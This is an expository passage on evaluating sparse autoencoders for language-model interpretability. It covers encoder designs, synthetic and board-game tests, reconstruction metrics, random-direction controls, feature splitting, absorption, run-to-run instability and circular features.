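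Shrinkage explains only part of the weakness of ReLU autoencoders. Gao and colleagues kept the same units on and refitted their values. As expected, the values rose on average for ReLU autoencoders but not for TopK ones. Refitting closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error, however. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, rescaling and shifting the values of a trained ReLU autoencoder removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the gated design's advantage. Most of the advantage came from learning better directions.

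### Which feature shapes each encoder can isolate

A half-space cannot isolate every feature. Suppose activations lie on a line, near 1 when they have one property and near 0 or 3 when they have others. No single cut-off separates the points near 1 from both other groups. This may happen in language models, where some properties seem to depend on the length of an activation vector as well as its direction.

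Hindupur and colleagues tested this with groups of points in a plane. The ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders each had a unit that isolated an outer group perfectly, with an F1 score of 1 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false reports). Another group was nearer the origin, and no straight line separated it from the rest. No ReLU or JumpReLU unit scored above 0.5 for that group. TopK's regions are more flexible, but its scores were mediocre for both groups.

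TopK has a different weakness. It assigns the same number of units to every input. A second experiment used points in 128 dimensions, divided into five groups that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 independent directions. TopK explained 80% of a group's variance only when $k$ was larger than that group's number of directions. The other autoencoders could use more units for groups that varied in more directions.

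Hindupur and colleagues then designed an encoder called SpaDE to address both problems. Each unit has a prototype, which is a point in activation space, and the unit's value depends on how close the activation vector is to its prototype relative to the others. With prototypes at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and a scale factor of 1, the middle unit is on only between 0 and 2.25. Unlike a half-space, this region is bounded on both sides. SpaDE isolated both groups in the plane perfectly, and in a vision model its best units matched image classes better than the best units of the other three designs.

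These experiments all used mutually exclusive groups, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. In superposition, features can be active together, and two active features can put the activation vector far from the prototype of either. Distance to a prototype may therefore work better for decoding categories than for decoding features that combine freely.

### Tests where the true features are known

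Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They trained autoencoders with one unit per feature and the right level of sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The best match among 3,200 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about a third.

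When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features (3 out of 3,200 for BatchTopK). When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. All four explained about 71% of the variance in this second case, so the variance explained did not reflect the difference in recovery.

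Interference is high in this setting. By the earlier formula, with active values of 1, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{20/100} = 0.45$. Even an encoder that used the true directions with a cut-off at 0.5 would falsely report about 400 features per input. Some of the failures may therefore occur because a one-step encoder cannot reliably distinguish active features from this much interference. TopK's success in the first setting shows that the directions themselves could be found.

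Board games offer a more natural test, because the rules specify much of what a model has to represent. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) used transformers trained on the written moves of chess and Othello games. Shi and colleagues report these chess results, where coverage measures how well single units classify properties of the board, and board reconstruction measures how well units chosen for high precision recover its state:

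| Decoder | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Best sparse autoencoders | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Sparse autoencoders on an untrained transformer | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The autoencoders clearly recovered information that the transformer had learned, but they missed much of what probes could decode from the same activations. The probes were trained with labels, so they show how much information was available, but the comparison is not a fair test of the two methods.

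A control in the same study shows that such scores can easily be misleading. At layer 1, where probes found little information about the board, the board reconstruction score was still 0.52. It fell to 0.01 when the score excluded pieces on their starting squares, which are easy to guess.

### Reconstruction and downstream loss

In language models, most studies measure how well an autoencoder preserves the activations or the model's predictions. A common measure replaces the activation with its reconstruction and computes

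$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss with the reconstruction} - \text{normal loss}}{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{normal loss}}.$$

Replacing the residual stream with zeros raises the loss so much that nearly any reconstruction scores well by comparison. If the normal loss is 2.0 and the loss with zeros is 12.0, a reconstruction that raises the loss to 2.2 scores 98%. Gao and colleagues' autoencoder with 16 million units scored 98.2% on GPT-4, but with its reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

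Reconstruction error also gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more, even if those directions have little effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an autoencoder in which 593 units formed a group around one high-variance direction. Replacing the activation's component along that direction with its value from another input barely changed the model's output, except at the first token. An autoencoder trained mainly to preserve the model's output used two units for the same direction.

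Conversely, a component that explains little of the variance can have a large effect on the model's output. The J-lens directions accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance of typical concept vectors. Shi and colleagues report that swapping that component for another concept's put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

### Autoencoders that barely leave their random start

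Korznikov and colleagues asked how much the usual scores depend on learning the right directions. They trained autoencoders with about 74,000 units on Gemma-2-2B, restricting one part of each. The mildest restriction kept every decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives their main scores.

| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
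| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of a language model predicting when a unit is on, from a description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of the best single unit at detecting a named concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact about a subject without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The gaps are small, but a direction can learn a lot while staying "near its random start". A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start has turned by 37 degrees, which can bring it to a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was initially perpendicular to it.

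A stricter control fixes the decoder directions completely. This reduced explained variance to 0.58 and the editing score from above 0.7 to about 0.6. Concept detection barely declined, and at one sparsity level the fixed and trained versions both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with so many units, some will match a concept by chance.

In both of these versions, the encoder, which determines the regions, was still trained. The most relevant control fixed the encoder weights at random values, so training could shift each boundary but not rotate it. This control scored 0.65 on concept detection, 0.05 below full training, and only about 30% of its units had a description accuracy above 0.7. The orientation of the boundaries therefore matters, though less than one might expect.

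Other tests separate trained from random directions more clearly. Researchers know how GPT-2 small decides which of two names should complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to..." Shi and colleagues report that editing a few units changed this decision much more effectively in trained autoencoders than in ones with fixed random decoders. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of autoencoders, which seems right.

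Descriptions of units need particular care because people also find patterns along random directions. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people looked for a pattern in the sentences that scored highest along a direction. They found one for 80% of the coordinates of a language model's activations, 82% of random directions, and 14% of random sets of sentences.

### Feature splitting

A wider autoencoder often replaces one unit with several narrower ones, such as separate units for apostrophes in different contexts. The model itself may make these finer distinctions, but the training objective can also cause splitting when no finer distinction exists. Shi and colleagues describe an example in which the data consisted of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalties, an autoencoder with 1,000 randomly constructed units had a lower loss than the best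 autoencoder with two units.

The best justification for splitting a unit is evidence that its parts affect the model differently. In GPT-2 small, one yes-or-no property of word order was spread over at least ten units, each active on a mostly separate set of prompts that was hard to describe. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that those units play different roles.

### Feature absorption

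In absorption, a unit for a general feature outputs zero whenever a unit for a more specific feature is on. Suppose "starts with S" has direction $w_1$ and "is the word *short*" has direction $w_2$, perpendicular to it. The word "short" has both features, so its activation is $w_1 + w_2$. Two units that each tracked one of these features would both take the value 1, for a total penalty of 2.

If the first unit's encoder weights tilt from $w_1$ to $w_1 - w_2$, its readout for "short" becomes 1 − 1 = 0, while other words that start with S still give 1. If the second unit's decoder direction also becomes $w_1 + w_2$, the reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty for "short" falls to 1, or to 1.41 with decoder directions of length 1. The penalty falls because the tilt turns the first unit's boundary so that "short" lies outside its region.

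Shi and colleagues describe a similar case in Gemma-2-2B, where a unit that detects words beginning with S quite well is off for "short". A unit for "short" is on instead, and removing it sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. No other unit had a comparable effect. A researcher who used the first unit to detect the letter S would miss such words without seeing any sign of a problem in the reconstruction.

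The most effective remedy for absorption so far is the Matryoshka design, which requires the first few units to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group, and so on. The early, general units then can't leave gaps for later, specific ones to fill. On the first-letter task, this reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 but lowered explained variance by two percentage points. However, Matryoshka was also one of the three designs that recovered few features in the synthetic test, and it did no better than other designs on board games.

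### Instability across training runs

If an autoencoder found the model's own features, training it again from a different starting point should give the same units, but results vary. In one comparison of two autoencoders with 3,072 units each, 94% of the units in the first had a counterpart in the second with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. But autoencoders trained only to preserve the model's output learned different units in each run.

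Shi and colleagues cite a study that explains part of the disagreement. In that study, the units that reappeared carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others were mostly rare and tied to surface details of the text, but their directions lay in a smaller space that was reproducible. Two runs may therefore find the same plane but different axes within it, in which case a claim about the plane can be sound even if a description of one axis is not.

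Agreement between runs also has to come from training. One design looked perfectly stable because every run began from the same calculated starting point, but its advantage disappeared when the starting points were independent.

### Features that lie on curves

Some properties seem to need more than one direction. The days of the week, for example, form a loop that takes two coordinates to describe. An autoencoder's unit values can't be negative, so it could cover the plane with four units, pointing right, left, up and down. On a circle of radius 1, their values would add up to between 1 and 1.41, averaging 1.27. With seven units, one for each day, the total would be only 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours seven separate detectors, none of which shows that the days form a circle.

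*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examined such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B with five autoencoder designs. Shi and colleagues report that the autoencoders used many more units than a shape had dimensions, and that individual units responded to limited stretches of it. Among the units for years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

One reply is to interpret units in groups. Statistics on which units are on together separated the units for colours, days and temperatures, while comparing decoder directions did not. A more basic reply is that a circle need not be a single curved feature. In the text network of Prieto and colleagues, the twelve months were separate yes-or-no features by construction, so a unit for each month would be correct. Their directions still formed a circle because neighbouring months tend to occur together. We therefore can't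 tell from the shape alone whether a circle in a language model is one curved feature or several separate ones.

### What each kind of score supports

A probe that works on new inputs shows that the property can be read from that layer with a weighted sum and a cut-off. It doesn't show that the model learned to represent the property or uses it. In the chess study, a probe on an untrained transformer scored 0.89 for the right to castle, which can be guessed from the move number and the form of the transcript. A probe's score therefore needs to be compared with the score on an untrained copy of the model. A probe is still usually better than a sparse autoencoder for detecting a property known in advance. Shi and colleagues cite tests with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifted inputs. In each, probes built on autoencoder units did worse on average than ordinary logistic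 regression.

A reconstruction score measures how much of the activation, or of the model's performance, is preserved when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activation. Reports of the score should state what it is measured against, since 98.2% and "10% of the compute" described the same autoencoder. They should also compare it with the score of an autoencoder whose directions are random. Even a much better score than that control would not establish that individual units correspond to features, because feature splitting and absorption can both occur without making reconstruction worse.

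Interventions support the strongest of the three claims, that a change of a certain size along a direction changes the output in a certain way on the inputs tested. Researchers should also report the effect of an equally large change along a random direction, and any other behaviours the intervention changes. Even when a direction has the effect, the autoencoder's unit may be off when the feature is present. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model in which 22 decoder directions closely matched true features. In a well-trained autoencoder, two of the corresponding units stayed off whenever their feature was present, and in a poorly trained one, up to 17 did.
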